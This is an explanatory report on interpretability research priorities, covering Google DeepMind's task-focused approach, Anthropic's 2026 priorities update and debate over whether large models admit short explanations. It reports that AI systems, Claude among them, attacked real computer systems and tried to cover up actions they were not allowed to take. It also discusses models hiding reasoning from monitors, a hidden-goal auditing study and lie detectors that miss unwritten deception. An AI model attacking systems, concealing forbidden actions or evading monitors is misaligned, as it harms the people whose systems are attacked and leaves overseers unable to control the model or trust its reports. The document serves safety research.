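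The team wants projects that aim for complete understanding to be judged by their usefulness on tasks too, though it doesn't claim that such understanding is impossible or that everyone should stop working on it. Its own experience is the best argument for this. It spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders more accurate, but later decided that it had learned little from the improvements because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. It learned more from trying to use the features, including the attempts that failed.

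*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this rewards the wrong research. According to the post, methods that look inside a model require extra resources, but people judge them against simpler methods that don't look inside. Research then survives because it beat the simpler method, whether or not it led to any understanding.

This objection is weaker because Google DeepMind accepts tasks that test understanding directly, not only tasks about detecting or changing a behaviour. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal had to find it. Predicting what will happen when someone changes the prompt or the activations also counts. But researchers can only set tests for problems they have thought of. A lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie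 now", and still miss deception that models never write down. The team gives this example itself and recommends looking regularly for ways a task could mislead.

One commenter on Leo Gao's essay worries that, in the longer term, training may teach a model to hide a simple internal signal if developers use that signal to decide how to train it. Deeper understanding might help them fix the cause instead, though the commenter offers this as a judgement, not an experimental result.

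### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. As of December 3, 2026, the team gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying models at other levels of abstraction, so its basic research no longer centres on circuits.

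The change matters partly because this team developed the transformer framework and attribution graphs. But Lindsey mostly describes new and urgent uses for interpretability, so the announcement isn't a judgment that circuits have failed.

One use of reading a model's internals is monitoring. Developers can often catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini, but this method is becoming less dependable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If less of the computation appears in the text, developers will have to read activations.

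The team also investigates incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and a partial answer can be enough if it identifies the cause.

These uses make internal methods more important and completeness less urgent. Partial work can be enough to explain a known incident, since the researcher needs to find only one cause, but to be confident that a model has no hidden tendency to cause another incident, the researcher also needs some grounds for ignoring everything that remains unexplained.

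### Is there a short explanation to find?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that complex systems such as large models can't be reduced to mechanisms simple enough for people to grasp. If they are right, better tools and more labour won't produce a short explanation of a whole model, because no such explanation exists.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* similarly argues that no person could hold a full explanation of a model in mind, because the world is very detailed and a model trained on descriptions of it takes in much of that detail. A defender could reply that nobody needs to, as long as people can answer any particular question, given time, by looking up the relevant parts. The commenter responds that a fully reliable answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it, which means accounting for all the detail again.

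The defender can weaken the claim again and accept answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter used to find this more promising, but now thinks that compensating heads and heads that work against the right answer make it hard in practice. Anyone who accepts incomplete answers is also already close to Google DeepMind's position. Even so, the commenter wants ambitious research to continue because it may produce new tools and may apply better to future models very different from today's.

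Another commenter asks whether researchers might end up with a separate good explanation for each small region of a model's possible inputs, but no single explanation for all of them. Attribution graphs are already somewhat like this, since each is accurate at best for one prompt and its close variants. Such a collection could still be useful for investigating incidents, but it would offer little reassurance about inputs nobody has examined.

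Perhaps only some of a model's computations have short explanations. Anthropic's researchers could reduce most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counting to a single curve, but the tables of the one-layer model from 2021 hold many separate facts about words that no formula can condense. Large models do both kinds of computation, and no one has measured how much of each they do.
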